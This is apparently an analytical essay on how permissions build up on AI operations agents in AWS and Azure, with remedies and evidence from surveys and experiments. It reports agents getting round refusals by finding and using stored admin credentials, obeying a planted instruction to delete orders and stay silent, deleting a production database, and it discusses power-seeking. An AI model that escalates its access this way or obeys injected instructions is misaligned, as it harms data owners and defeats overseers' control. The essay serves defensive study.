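
The weakness is that the tool repairs any denial, including a correct one. If someone approves every repair, an agent that starts with permissions $G_0$ and meets refusals on requests $q_1, \dots, q_k$ ends up with

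$$G_k = G_0 \cup \{q_1, \dots, q_k\},$$

apart from anything a permission limit or an explicit deny still blocks. The required set $R$ appears nowhere in this formula. The policy becomes a list of everything the agent has ever tried to do. An audit of unused permissions won't find the excess either, because the agent retries each request as soon as it has the permission, so every added permission has been used at least once.

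AWS intended the assistant to do this without supervision. In the talk, Luo described giving an assistant a task and leaving for a coffee while it cleared one access-denied error after another. In the demonstration, Kiro called the repair tool and deployed the new policy to the speaker's account.

At first, the assistant could give AWS's IAM Policy Autopilot its own policy to apply. Since version 0.2.2, the tool derives the policy from the error message, shows it to the user and applies it only after confirmation, according to NewReleases' *awslabs/iam-policy-autopilot 0.2.2*. The tool fails if the assistant's software can't ask the user for confirmation. The assistant can still substitute a different resource, so the user has to check the resource. On the command line, version 0.1.4 had a `--yes` option that applied changes without asking, and a team could use it in a script.

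### Whether an operations agent can change permissions

AWS and Microsoft handle this differently in their own operations agents. The ready-made policy for changes by AWS DevOps Agent (now AWS Ops Agent) allows nearly everything, but the only IAM action it allows is listing roles. The agent also has built-in refusals that no approval can override. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) quotes AWS documentation saying that these cover deleting resources, changing permissions boundaries and passing a role to another service. Passing a role can broaden an agent's access because an agent that can start a server under a powerful role can use that role's permissions through the server.

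Azure SRE Agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool, and Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* lists `az role assignment create`, which gives an identity a role, among its examples. The command needs approval when approvals are on, and it fails if the agent's identity isn't allowed to assign roles. But the agent can then ask to borrow an administrator's credentials for the task. If the administrator agrees and is allowed to assign roles, the agent can create a role assignment that remains after the loan ends.

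An agent that can't choose, request or write broader access can still influence who has access, because people act on its advice. AWS Fundamentals' *AWS just shipped an AI on call engineer* reports that AWS DevOps Agent traced one failure to a program that lacked permission to write to its database table, and identified the deployment responsible. A diagnosis this precise helps the engineer add only the missing permission.

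Bad advice from an agent can lead people to widen access. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which broke the story. An employee followed the advice, which exposed large amounts of company and user data to engineers who weren't authorised to see it. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says the exposure lasted over two hours, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* says nearly two. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and confirmed that it had happened, but said that no user data was mishandled.

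In the accounts cited here, the agent's only unapproved action was posting a message. A person used their own permissions to make the change that opened up the data, and it expanded other employees' access, not the agent's. A narrower role for the agent would therefore not have prevented it, though a rule against posting without approval might have. Some retellings differ from these accounts and say the agent opened up the data itself.

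### Persistence or a wish for power

An agent that seeks broader access may only be trying to finish its task. It could also want the access itself, for some later purpose or because more control helps with almost any goal. The resulting grant looks the same in a policy, but the two explanations predict different behaviour. An agent trying to finish its task would likely seek more access when narrower access fails, ask for about as much as the failed step needs, and lose interest in the access once the task is done. An agent that seeks power would likely take extra access even when narrower access is enough, and try to keep it.

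GPT-5.2's results fit persistence better. Of its 53 over-privileged choices, 48 came after at least one failure. In another ToolPrivBench run, the small model Qwen3-4B had to correct the date on an article and found the usual publishing tool down for maintenance. It wrote that an administrator override might work because the usual tool was unavailable, then made the correction and stopped. A model's written reasoning doesn't prove why it acted, but persistence is enough to explain this run.

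The choices that models made before any failure are harder to interpret. A model may have chosen the stronger tool because it looked more likely to work, or because engineers in its training data do the same. ToolPrivBench can't distinguish these explanations from a preference for power, because the stronger tool always completes the task and each run ends soon afterwards. The agent never has a chance to keep access it no longer needs.

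Anthropic distinguishes overeager agents, which understand the goal but go beyond what the user would allow, from agents that misjudge the effects of an action and agents that pursue a goal of their own. One of its overeager agents hit an authentication error partway through a task and searched configuration files for other tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS did. Anthropic wrote that it did not see agents pursuing their own goals in practice, though it was judging its own models. In October 2026, it reported that Claude had often worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which would fit either a persistent agent or a power-seeking one.

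A better test would offer an agent extra permissions that don't help with its task and see whether it takes them. It could also let the agent finish a job with temporary access, then ask it whether the access should continue. The results would affect the choice of remedy, because more reliable tools and a quick way to request a narrow permission should reduce escalation by an agent that escalates only to finish its task, but would do little about one that seeks access for its own sake.

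## Grants that stay after the incident, and how unused access is removed

Emergency permissions can easily outlast the emergency because a team can close an incident without removing them. In the Lambda example, the engineer attached AdministratorAccess to the agent's role so that the agent could check its repair. Suppose the agent confirms that the errors have stopped, and the next day the team agrees that deployments need a better test and closes the ticket. The agent works as intended, but its role still has AdministratorAccess, which lets it delete every database in the account.

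IAM doesn't remove this grant automatically. The agent's credentials expire within hours, but the policy stays on the role, so every new set of credentials includes administrator access. The engineer on call was able to change the role but may not be responsible for it, and nobody took on the job of changing it back.

The engineer probably made the change by hand in AWS's web console. Many teams define their cloud settings in text files, known as infrastructure code, and use a program such as Terraform to apply them. If the engineer edited a policy that the files define, Terraform will undo the edit the next time it runs, perhaps in the middle of another repair. If the engineer attached an extra policy, Terraform will often miss it, because it normally checks only the attachments listed in the files. A colleague who reviews the files then sees a narrower role than the one IAM enforces.

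Someone may find the policy months later and still leave it unchanged. DevToCash's *Build an IAM Right-Sizing Agent* (2026), a guide to tightening AWS roles, describes roles to which someone attached AdministratorAccess "temporarily" in 2023. According to the guide, nobody narrows these roles because the person who knew what each one needed has left, and breaking a production deployment is worse than leaving the access in place.

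That may be true for the person who would remove the access and false for the organisation. Let $q$ be the chance that a legitimate task will need the permission in the coming year, $c$ the cost of the failure if it is missing, and $h$ the expected loss from misuse over the same year. Removal benefits the organisation when $h > qc$. An engineer who would get all the blame for a failure, but bears only a share $\beta$ of the loss from misuse, benefits only when

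$$\beta h > qc.$$

With $q = 5\%$, $c = 20{,}000$ dollars and $h = 5{,}000$ dollars, removal saves the organisation 4,000 dollars a year. If $\beta$ is 5%, the engineer compares a benefit of 250 dollars with an expected cost of 1,000 dollars and leaves the access in place.

### People who decide access and people who change it

Organisations had trouble withdrawing access long before they used the cloud. In *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management*, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2009) interviewed thirteen people who managed access to doors or file systems at two universities and three non-profit organisations. The policy makers, who knew who should have access, were usually different people from the policy implementers, who could change the system. The implementers' biggest difficulty was knowing what to change and when, while the policy makers often couldn't see which rules were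 in force.

Six of the interviewees said nobody had told them about staff changes that should have affected someone's access. One of them, whom the paper calls Ralf, disabled people's accounts as soon as he heard they had left, and then got complaints because their departments wanted to give the accounts to someone else. Similarly, if a second team starts using an agent's role, removing a leftover permission may break work that the first team knows nothing about.

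Leftover access can have severe consequences. Bauer and colleagues cite the French bank Société Générale, which reported a trading loss of 7.2 billion dollars in 2008. An employee had moved from monitoring trades to making them and had kept access rights from his old job.

For an operations agent, the policy maker is probably the team that runs the service, since it knows which repairs the agent should make. The implementer is the platform or security team that manages IAM. During an outage, the engineer on call does both jobs for a few minutes. Afterwards, the platform team can see the new policy but doesn't know why it was added, while the service team knows the reason but may never look at the policy.

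The interviewees especially disliked exceptions to their normal rules because they found them hard to manage and easy to forget. Four interviewees tried to ban exceptions. One of the four, David, refused to put any into his door system, so the security guards kept a separate list of people they could let into certain rooms.

Another interviewee, Kevin, handled emergencies better. He fitted the laboratory doors with keypads and gave each keypad an administrator code. If someone who was locked out called him at home, he read them the code and changed it the next day. The change cancelled access for everyone who had heard the code, and Kevin didn't have to work out which of them also had a key.

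A team could do something similar with a separate emergency role that the agent can assume only while an engineer allows it. When the outage ends, the engineer closes the role, and the agent's everyday permissions stay as they were. The engineer still has to remember to do this, as Kevin had to, but closing one role is much simpler than finding the emergency permissions among all the others.

Thirteen interviews can't show how common these problems are, and none of the organisations was a for-profit company. The comparison with the cloud is also inexact, because a list of people who can open a door is easy to read, while an IAM policy may cover thousands of actions. A policy maker will probably find mistakes harder to spot in an IAM policy. But AWS records what a role has done, which a metal key can't do.

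### Access reviews

In an access review, someone who knows who should have access checks the list of people who have it. Two of the interviewees, Beth and Sara, reviewed the lists for their department's doors once or twice a year, though they wanted to do so more often. They occasionally found people who shouldn't have been on the lists. David sent lists to policy makers every month. Bauer and colleagues doubted how well this worked, because Beth and Sara also received lists regularly but reviewed them only once or twice a year.

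We can estimate how long an unneeded grant survives under reviews like these. Suppose the reviews are $P$ months apart and each one catches a share $d$ of the unneeded grants. On average, a grant waits half an interval for its first review and another full interval each time a reviewer misses it, so it lasts

$$P\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

months. If a team reviews the role every six months and catches half of the leftovers, a grant lasts nine months. An agent that receives one emergency grant a month will then carry about nine leftover grants at any time. Monthly reviews would reduce this to 1.5, but only if someone actually reads the lists.

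The share $d$ depends on what the reviewer can see. In September 2026, GitHub (2026) let its enterprise customers export a list of every credential that can reach their code, with its owner, permissions, expiry date and last-use date. Such a list could help a reviewer notice a forgotten token like the one the agent at PocketOS found. It is less helpful for a token that an agent uses every day, because one date for the whole token doesn't show which of its permissions the agent uses.

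Many organisations don't have a complete list of their agents. According to Strata's *CSA SURVEY REPORT 2026* (2026), which summarises a survey by the industry body Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), 21% keep a real-time inventory of their agents.

### Survey figures on ownership and rotation

Another Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) survey, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), has more detail on how organisations manage agents' access. It collected answers from 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026, and the CSA published the results on 23 March. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

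Among respondents, 28% said the security team was mainly responsible for how agents authenticate and get access, 21% named development or engineering, 19% IT and 9% the identity team. Another 9% said there was no clear owner. The figures in Strata's summary differ (39% security, 32% IT and 13% AI functions), but they come from the other survey, so the difference doesn't show a change over time.

The number without a clear owner is smaller than one might expect, but a security team can be responsible for agents in general without knowing that somebody widened one agent's role. Digital IT News' *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security Report Released* reports that 78% of organisations in a third CSA survey, paid for by the security company Oasis, had no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities.

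Baron also asked how often organisations rotate the credentials that agents use, which means replacing them with new ones:

| How often | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Continuously or for each use | 20% |
| Daily or weekly | 17% |
| Monthly or less often | 21% |
| Rarely or never | 9% |
| Unsure | 33% |

Some of the unsure respondents may have had no agent credentials to rotate, since 18% said their organisation used no agents. Among those who gave a frequency, 13% rotated credentials rarely or never and 55% did so at least weekly.

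Rotating an agent's credentials protects against a stolen credential but has no effect on permission drift, because each new credential has the same permissions as the role. If the role has AdministratorAccess, the agent keeps that access even if its credentials are replaced every hour.

To limit an agent's access, 49% of respondents would disable its identity, 49% would revoke its session tokens and 42% would shut down the machine it runs on. Only 33% would remove or change its policies in real time. Baron notes that shutting an agent down doesn't necessarily correct its permissions. If the team restarts the agent under the same role, it will have the same excess permissions.

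Researchers have also given less attention to removing access. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that carry information from one task to the next, counting permissions and credentials as part of that information. They found that the literature focuses more on accumulating and retrieving this information than on governing it or giving it up. They describe this as a qualitative pattern in a selected set of works, so it indicates where research is thin but does not measure what deployed agents can do.

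### Removing unused access step by step

Suppose the team finally decides to narrow the agent's role. AWS provides tools for most of the work, and DevToCash combines several of them in an AI agent that drafts the change and leaves the decision to a person. With the option of a draft generated from logs, the process looks like this:

1. The team asks IAM when the role last used each service. For some services, IAM also gives the date for individual actions, but for others it gives only one date for the whole service. The guide's agent also takes into account how long the role has existed, up to 400 days, because a month-old role can't have a year of evidence.
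2. IAM Access Analyzer lists the permissions that the role hasn't used within a set period, which is 90 days in the guide. AWS offers these findings for a whole organisation as well as for single accounts, so they can reveal broad roles that nobody was thinking about.
3. The team drafts a narrower policy. Access Analyzer can generate one from CloudTrail logs, or a person or AI model can write one from the first two reports.
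4. An AWS check called CheckNoNewAccess compares the draft with the existing policy. If $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ are the sets of requests that the two policies allow, the draft passes only when $A_{\text{new}} \subseteq A_{\text{old}}$.
5. A person reviews the change and applies it. The guide's agent then watches CloudTrail for access-denied errors from the role, and proposes going back to the old policy if the change has broken something.

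CheckNoNewAccess is useful when a person or model rewrites a long policy and accidentally includes a wildcard that grants more access than the old policy did. But it doesn't check whether the draft keeps the access the agent needs, so a policy that allows nothing would pass.

The check is also weakest when the leftover emergency grant is broadest. For example, every draft passes when compared with AdministratorAccess, because no draft can add permissions to it. The team would learn more by comparing the draft with the policy from before the outage, which is probably in the history of its infrastructure code.

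The team could have removed the emergency access the morning after the outage without analyzing logs. The engineer knew which policy to detach, and detaching it would have restored the role's earlier permissions exactly. The team needs logs now only because it waited until nobody remembered which permissions had been added for the emergency.

A change to the infrastructure code may also fail to remove the grant. DevToCash's agent replaces the policy in the Terraform files, but the engineer attached AdministratorAccess by hand. Unless Terraform is configured to remove attachments the files don't list, it can apply the new, narrow policy and leave AdministratorAccess attached, and the agent would keep all its permissions. The team has to check the live role as well as the files after the change.

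### Why an agent's logs mislead

A 90-day window misses a yearly recovery task for most of the year, and most incidents don't keep to a schedule anyway. If faults that need a permission occur at random, $\rho$ times a year on average, the chance that a window of $W$ years contains none of them is

$$e^{-\rho W}.$$

This gives the following chances that a necessary permission will look unused:

| Average time between faults that need it | 90-day window | 400-day window |
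|---|---|---|
| One month | 5% | Less than 0.01% |
| One year | 78% | 33% |
| Three years | 92% | 69% |

Even a 400-day window misses a need that arises once a year on average a third of the time. The figure may be higher for an agent, because it can diagnose the same fault in different ways and so may not use the permission when the fault occurs.

A longer window, however, makes it more likely that an unnecessary permission will look necessary. Agents sometimes make a privileged call when a weaker one would do. Suppose an agent makes one particular needless call in a share $w$ of its investigations. After $N$ investigations, the chance that the logs contain at least one such call is

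$$1 - (1 - w)^N.$$

If $w$ is 1% and the agent carries out 200 investigations in 90 days, the chance is 87%. Over 400 days at the same pace, it is more than 99.9%. One call is enough because last-accessed data gives only the date of the latest use. IAM's data also includes attempts that it refused, so an action can have a recent date even if the agent never succeeded in using it.

No window can therefore solve both problems, and the team can't check the logs against an agent's code as it could for an ordinary program.

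An agent that learns from earlier tasks can make a leftover grant look even more necessary. Ding and colleagues warn that such an agent may repeat a procedure that worked before, even when it no longer fits the situation. If an agent learned a repair while it had administrator access, it may keep using the privileged step in later incidents. The team will then find recent, repeated use of a permission that the agent received by accident.

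Watching for denials after the change has the same blind spots. If the team removes a permission that the agent needs, the error may not appear until the next outage, when the engineer on call has a strong reason to attach AdministratorAccess again. When IAM correctly refuses a call the agent doesn't need to make, someone may mistake the error for a fault in the new policy and restore the old one.

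A team can reduce these errors by having the agent rehearse rare recovery tasks in a test account before anyone narrows the role. The team then lists the permissions the agent needs there as exceptions, and records the task and a responsible person for each one. Reviewers should also check whether the repair really depended on the permissions the agent did use, starting with those that delete data or change access. This takes hours of skilled work, so few teams could do it for every permission.

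### Grants with an end date

An engineer can avoid later clean-up by giving an emergency grant an end date. IAM policies can contain conditions, and one of them compares the time of a request with a fixed time. This statement lets the agent redirect traffic for one function until 7:20 on the morning of the outage:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "lambda:UpdateAlias",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:lambda:us-east-1:111122223333:function:production-orders",
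  "Condition": {
    "DateLessThan": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2026-12-01T07:20:00Z"}
  }
}
```

Once the end date in a policy statement's condition passes, the statement grants nothing, even if it stays in the policy for years. An engineer can't add this condition to AdministratorAccess because AWS maintains that policy, but can write a new policy with the same permissions and an end date.

The main benefit of expiring grants is that if someone forgets to extend one, the agent fails and a person finds out, whereas nobody notices when someone forgets to remove a standing grant. David, one of the administrators in the 2009 interviews, entered temporary staff into his door system with start and end dates. He said this worked well, though the system occasionally locked someone out because a policy maker had forgotten to tell him about a change of plan.

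If a four-hour grant expires before an outage is fixed, the repair stops until someone renews the grant. Engineers who have had this happen may set the next grant to last a week or a year, which defeats much of the purpose of a time limit. But this problem is small compared with the extra access that builds up when teams rely on reviews. With one emergency grant a month, four-hour grants give the agent extra access for 48 hours a year. With the half-yearly reviews in the earlier example, the agent has about nine leftover grants all year round.

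Grants need their own expiry dates, even when credentials expire. AWS is previewing separate identities for agents, and 林 (2026), in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*, reports how long their credentials last. A signed token called a JWT lasts at most an hour. An X.509 certificate lasts 12 hours by default, and an administrator can shorten that to as little as one hour. These limits reduce the time in which a thief could use a stolen credential, but they don't remove a leftover grant, because the agent can collect a new credential and keep using the grant.

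### Limits that hold during an emergency

A permission limit can make a leftover grant less dangerous, though it doesn't remove the grant. DevToCash gives its clean-up agent a policy that explicitly denies changes to IAM, so the agent couldn't rewrite its own permissions even if an engineer attached AdministratorAccess to its role. Unlike a review, this protection doesn't depend on anyone noticing the grant.

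This protection depends on the list of denied actions being complete. The guide presents its policy as denying every IAM write, but none of the policy's wildcards, such as `iam:Put*`, `iam:Create*` and `iam:Update*`, matches `iam:SetDefaultPolicyVersion`. That action switches a policy to another stored version. An agent with leftover administrator access could therefore restore a broad policy version that the team had just replaced, if AWS still stored that version.

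Limits also block legitimate repairs. A team that forbids its agent to delete anything will have to delete a corrupted server by hand. This is often a reasonable trade-off, since a person with the right access can do it, but at night it takes longer than letting the agent finish.

During an outage, an engineer may remove the limit on an agent's role instead of adding a grant. That can be much worse, because every old grant the limit was blocking takes effect at once. After two years there could be ten of these grants, and the engineer may not know about any of them. People who can attach policies to an agent's role should therefore need a second person's approval to remove its limits.

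### Credentials for a single task

Narrower credentials for each task limit what an agent can do even when its role is too broad. AWS Ops Agent gets such credentials for approved changes, but a team that builds its own agent has to arrange them itself. According to AWS, an agent's execution role on AgentCore applies to everything the agent does, and a customer can't narrow the role for one run in the settings. The agent's code can instead get narrower, temporary credentials by calling the AWS operation AssumeRole with a session policy.

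An agent that can run arbitrary commands can bypass the session policy, because it still has the execution role's own credentials. To prevent this, the team has to give the execution role very little access and have a separate program, which the agent can't change, choose the session policy so that the agent doesn't set its own limits.

An older operation, GetFederationToken, also returns credentials that a session policy can narrow, and they last between 15 minutes and 36 hours. But the calling program needs an IAM user's long-term keys. AWS's *GetFederationToken* says the operation is suitable where those keys can be kept safe, usually on a server. If the agent can read the keys, the narrow credentials offer little protection.

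Someone also has to write a policy for each task. A detailed policy may not fit, because AWS compresses session policies and tags into a packed format with its own size limit. AWS warns in *GetDelegatedAccessToken* that a request can fail for this reason even when it meets the other limits. An agent that needs 300 log groups during an investigation may need a wildcard in its session policy, which restores some of the excess permissions.

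In Baron's survey, 40% of the respondents who could estimate how long it takes to set up and maintain authentication for a typical agent said four days or more. These estimates cover any method of authentication, and separate credentials for each task would probably take longer.

Some newer services issue tokens when an agent's code asks for them. Zandi, Sabic and Voytenko (2026) describe one, their company Vercel's product Vercel Connect, in *The end of credential sprawl for agents*. The code can request permission to read a repository for one step and permission to open an issue for the next. How narrow a token can be depends on the service it is for. GitHub allows a token that can only read a single repository, but other services may not offer tokens that narrow.

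Vercel's tokens expire and refresh automatically, but the connection between the agent's project and the outside service is a standing grant. It stays in place until someone removes it, even if the team has stopped using the agent.

Amazon Cognito, AWS's service for signing in users, now lets an agent acting for a user trade the user's token for a new one that works with a single service (*Amazon Cognito Adds Token Exchange, So Agents Stop Forwarding User Tokens*, 2026). This prevents that service from using the token elsewhere, but the exchange alone doesn't stop the agent from doing more within the service than its task requires.

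In late November 2026, AWS launched the GetScopedCredentials operation. Steele (2026) calls it "extremely relevant" to limiting what agents can access in the cloud in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*. It is too new for anyone to know how widely teams will use it or how narrowly they will scope the credentials.

Most of the evidence for task credentials comes from vendors' own descriptions. Zandi and colleagues quote a customer who says that short-lived tokens removed a whole class of security risk. This is encouraging, but it isn't a measurement. A useful test would be to run the same agent through the same incidents with a standing role and with task credentials, then compare the excess permissions, the failed repairs and the time engineers spent on each.

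Task credentials can also make a leftover grant easier to ignore. If every session policy is narrow, AdministratorAccess on the underlying role causes no visible trouble, so removing it seems less urgent. If the team later replaces its agent with a ready-made one that can't use session policies, and gives it the same role, the new agent can do everything AdministratorAccess allows.

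## What the accumulated permissions do to least privilege

Wildcards, emergency grants and permissions added to fix denied requests often end up on the same role. In an invented example, an online shop gives an operations agent a role in January with exactly the 30 permissions its three tasks need, counting each pair of an action and a resource as one permission. By the end of June, the role has 214 permissions.

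| Month | What changes | Granted | Required | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | The agent starts with an exact policy | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| February | An engineer clears an access-denied error by granting ten actions on a message queue, and the agent needs one of them | 40 | 31 | 9 |
| March | The agent has to read deployment reports, so an engineer grants `s3:*` on their bucket (106 permissions) | 146 | 32 | 114 |
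| May | The agent takes on a fourth task, deleting old reports, which needs 11 more permissions; the wildcard already covers three | 154 | 43 | 111 |
| June | During an outage, an engineer grants all 60 actions on the orders database, and nobody removes them afterwards | 214 | 43 | 171 |

By June, 80% of the role's permissions are excess. The excess falls only in May, because that month's new task needs three permissions that the wildcard had already granted. But the agent also gained eight permissions in May, so a falling excess doesn't mean the agent can do less damage.

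Like default roles and broad tokens, the wildcard also becomes harder to remove, because the new task of deleting old reports depends on it.

### Excess for a role and excess for a task

Suppose the team cleans up the role in July and leaves only the 43 required permissions. The role now has no excess, but the agent still has far more access than it needs for any one task. If the tasks have no permissions in common, the numbers might look like this:

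| Task | Permissions the task needs | Other permissions the agent has |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause of errors | 18 | 25 |
| Rolling back deployments | 8 | 35 |
| Writing a weekly deployment report | 6 | 37 |
| Deleting old reports | 11 | 32 |

In the earlier notation, the excess for task $t$ is $G \setminus R_t$, and the excess for the role is

$$G \setminus \bigcup_t R_t = \bigcap_t \,(G \setminus R_t).$$

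A permission is therefore excess for the role only if no task needs it. As a team gives one agent more tasks, each permission becomes easier to justify, and the agent has more access that its current task doesn't need. If $k$ tasks need equally many permissions and share none, $(k-1)/k$ of the role's permissions are unneeded for any given task, or 75% for four tasks and 95% for 20. Real tasks overlap, which lowers these figures. Parkinson and colleagues also note that one set of permissions that is enough for every task will often exceed what any single task requires.

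Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request, even if the agent's permissions allow it. By this definition, the shop's agent escalates if it rolls back a deployment while writing the weekly report. The definition is hard to apply because, as they concede, the minimum is often not known in advance. They also assume that agents overstep only in response to hostile input, but the agents that Yang and colleagues tested with ToolPrivBench overstepped without it.

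### Permissions that lead to further permissions

Some permissions let an agent obtain others, so counting permissions can badly understate what it can do. Suppose the engineer in June had granted only `iam:PutRolePolicy` on the agent's own role, instead of the 60 database permissions. The total would have risen by just one, to 155, but the agent could then write itself new policies granting access to anything in the account not blocked by a permission limit or explicit deny.

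Two permissions that are harmless separately can also be powerful together, for example, when an agent can create a Lambda function and pass a powerful role to it. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft warns that several reasonable roles can combine in this way, and recommends tools that analyse an agent's permissions as a whole.

To find everything an agent can reach, let $F(S)$ be the permissions that an agent with the set $S$ can gain in one step, and repeat

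$$S_0 = G, \qquad S_{i+1} = S_i \cup F(S_i)$$

until nothing new appears. The final set is the agent's reachable access. One such step is reading a stored password.

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) tested whether agents take such a step. They gave small language models restricted identities on eight database systems, but left an administrator's name and password in an ordinary table. The agents saw the password in 106 of 4,032 trials and used it in 24. In 18 of those 24, the task was to add a field to the orders data, which the restricted identity couldn't do. The database refused the change, and the agent looked through the tables, found the password and made the change as administrator. Two of the other six uses permanently destroyed data.

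The agents rarely found the password, but they used it in almost a quarter of the trials in which they saw it. In a separate task designed to tempt them, they never found it and instead tried to log in under guessed identities in 127 of 288 trials, and always failed. The models had only 8 to 12 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the much larger models that companies use. But the weakness, a powerful credential within the agent's reach, was the same as at PocketOS and doesn't depend on the model.

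### How an unused permission causes harm

An unused permission does no damage. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) argues that people's habits have protected companies that grant too much access, since even workers who open an application use only 17% of their permissions in it. An agent has no reason to make most of the calls its role allows, so Cyera goes too far in concluding that an agent with the same access will use all of it. But a single bad call can be enough to cause damage, and it can happen in several ways.

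An agent with excess permissions can do damage by following a mistaken plan. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database during a freeze on changes. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the incident as an offline test in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. In their version, the agent fixes a bug and runs the project's tests, as a careful engineer would, but the tests recreate a table in a database that the live site also uses, which wipes 1,206 records. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions. No records disappeared in 15 control sessions where the tests used a temporary database. An instruction not to delete data may not prevent this mistake, because the deletion is an unintended side effect of running the tests. Running them under an identity without write access to the production database would prevent it.

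An attacker can also plant an instruction in something the agent reads. Kaya and colleagues asked agents to summarise recent support notes, one of which contained an instruction for automated assistants to delete every cancelled order and not mention it. On the four systems that use standard SQL (the usual database query language), agents that read the note obeyed it in 35% to 48% of trials. The restricted identities on three of these systems could delete orders too, because the vendors, in their advice on least privilege, allow applications to delete rows. Summarising notes requires only reading them, so the damage came from permissions the task didn't need.

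A thief who steals an agent's credential can use it without going through the agent, so only the permissions limit what the thief can do, not the model's training or the agent's approval prompts. tianpan.co's *AI Agent Permission Creep* cites an August 2025 attack in which tokens stolen from a single Salesforce integration, Drift, gave attackers access to more than 700 customers' environments. Such credentials aren't hard to find. According to *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a survey of public GitHub code found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, and 2,117 of them still worked.

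### The survey behind the 76% and 17% figures

It is harder to show that excess permissions cause more incidents overall. According to the tianpan.co post, 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI had security incidents, compared with 17% of those that enforced least privilege. These figures come from the survey behind the 4.5-fold difference mentioned earlier. Teleport (2026) commissioned it from Eleven Market Research, which interviewed the 205 leaders in December 2025.

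Teleport's survey counted suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones. *2026 Research* (Pitts, 2026), Teleport's own account of the results, reports that 35% of respondents had confirmed an AI-related incident and another 24% only suspected one. The survey also covered much more than operations agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports that Teleport's definition of AI in infrastructure included chat-based operations and compliance automation.

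"Over-privileged" may not mean what it means here, either. Pitts reports that 70% of respondents said their AI systems had more access than a person in the same role would get. If these are the over-privileged organisations and the other 30% are the least-privilege ones, the overall incident rate should be

$$0.70 \times 76\% + 0.30 \times 17\% \approx 58\%,$$

which is almost exactly the 59% that Teleport reports. The survey therefore probably compared AI systems with people, and most of the 70% said the AI had only slightly more access. An agent that does more kinds of work than a person may need more access, so this is a rough measure of excess. It would also mean that the 17% stands for about ten organisations.

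This gap is too large to be due to chance, but other differences between the organisations might explain it. Incidents were also more common among organisations that were confident in their AI deployments (72% against 33%) and those that relied heavily on static credentials such as long-lived keys (67% against 47%). Organisations that use AI heavily could have both more access to manage and more incidents.

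Another factor, such as heavy AI use, could produce the whole gap in incident rates between over-privileged companies and the rest, but only if it were very closely tied to both permissions and incidents. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 700 use AI heavily and 300 use it lightly. Among the heavy users, 665 are over-privileged, and 80% have an incident regardless of permissions. Among the light users, 30 are over-privileged, and 10% have an incident, again regardless of permissions. The incident rate is then 77% among over-privileged companies and 18% among the rest, even though permissions have no effect.

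Causation could also run the other way, since a company that has had an incident is more likely to check its AI systems' access and find it excessive. Teleport sells access controls, and its chief executive concludes that the access, rather than the AI, is unsafe. The survey can't support that conclusion, though it is a good reason to run an experiment.

### What experiments with narrower permissions found

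In an experiment by Kaya and colleagues, agents worked on the same tasks with either the identity from each database's quick-start guide, usually an administrator, or a restricted identity that generally followed the vendor's advice. The table shows how many of 432 trials with each identity ended in the permanent loss of rows that the agent should have left alone. The last two columns exclude trials in which the only rows lost were in a backup copy.

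| Database | Any protected rows, default identity | Any protected rows, restricted identity | Original rows, default identity | Original rows, restricted identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valkey | 57 | 1 | 48 | 0 |
| Kafka | 49 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| MySQL | 66 | 30 | 31 | 29 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 22 | 21 | 21 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| ClickHouse | 17 | 16 | 17 | 15 |
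| Cassandra | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

*For ClickHouse, the default identity has 431 trials.*

The restricted identity protected the original rows only where it blocked the operation that destroyed them. On Valkey, nearly all the losses came from commands that empty a whole database, which the restricted identity couldn't run. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, it couldn't drop or empty a table with one command, but it could still delete rows. When an agent needed to free disk space and the database rejected such a command, the agent sometimes deleted the rows instead, in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

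Kaya and colleagues separated the original rows only after seeing their first results, and each database had only about a dozen different tasks, so the figures for any one system are uncertain. But the mechanism is convincing, and it suggests that which permissions a team removes matters more than how many. In the shop example, removing the right to delete the orders database could save the company, while removing the nine unneeded queue permissions would do little.

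Wang and colleagues tested causes across many more incidents. They found 72 that did harm in practice, 62 of which involved no attacker. They attributed 23 to an agent acting on the wrong target and 21 to unchecked authority. When they rebuilt incidents of unchecked authority, five models caused harm in 29% to 44% of sessions, but in at most 3% of control sessions. This is strong evidence that the causes they removed mattered. But "unchecked authority" includes missing confirmations and spending limits as well as overbroad permissions, so the result doesn't measure the effect of overbroad permissions alone.

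### How many of Cyera's 188 cases turned on permissions

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) is a collection of incidents by Cyera, which sells data security products. Halamish and Tokarev started from 7,246 public reports and found 188 cases in which an AI system did harm without an attacker. They put 59 incidents in a class that combines missing access controls, agents that bypassed guardrails and agents that took over a developer's privileges, but they don't say how many involved each.

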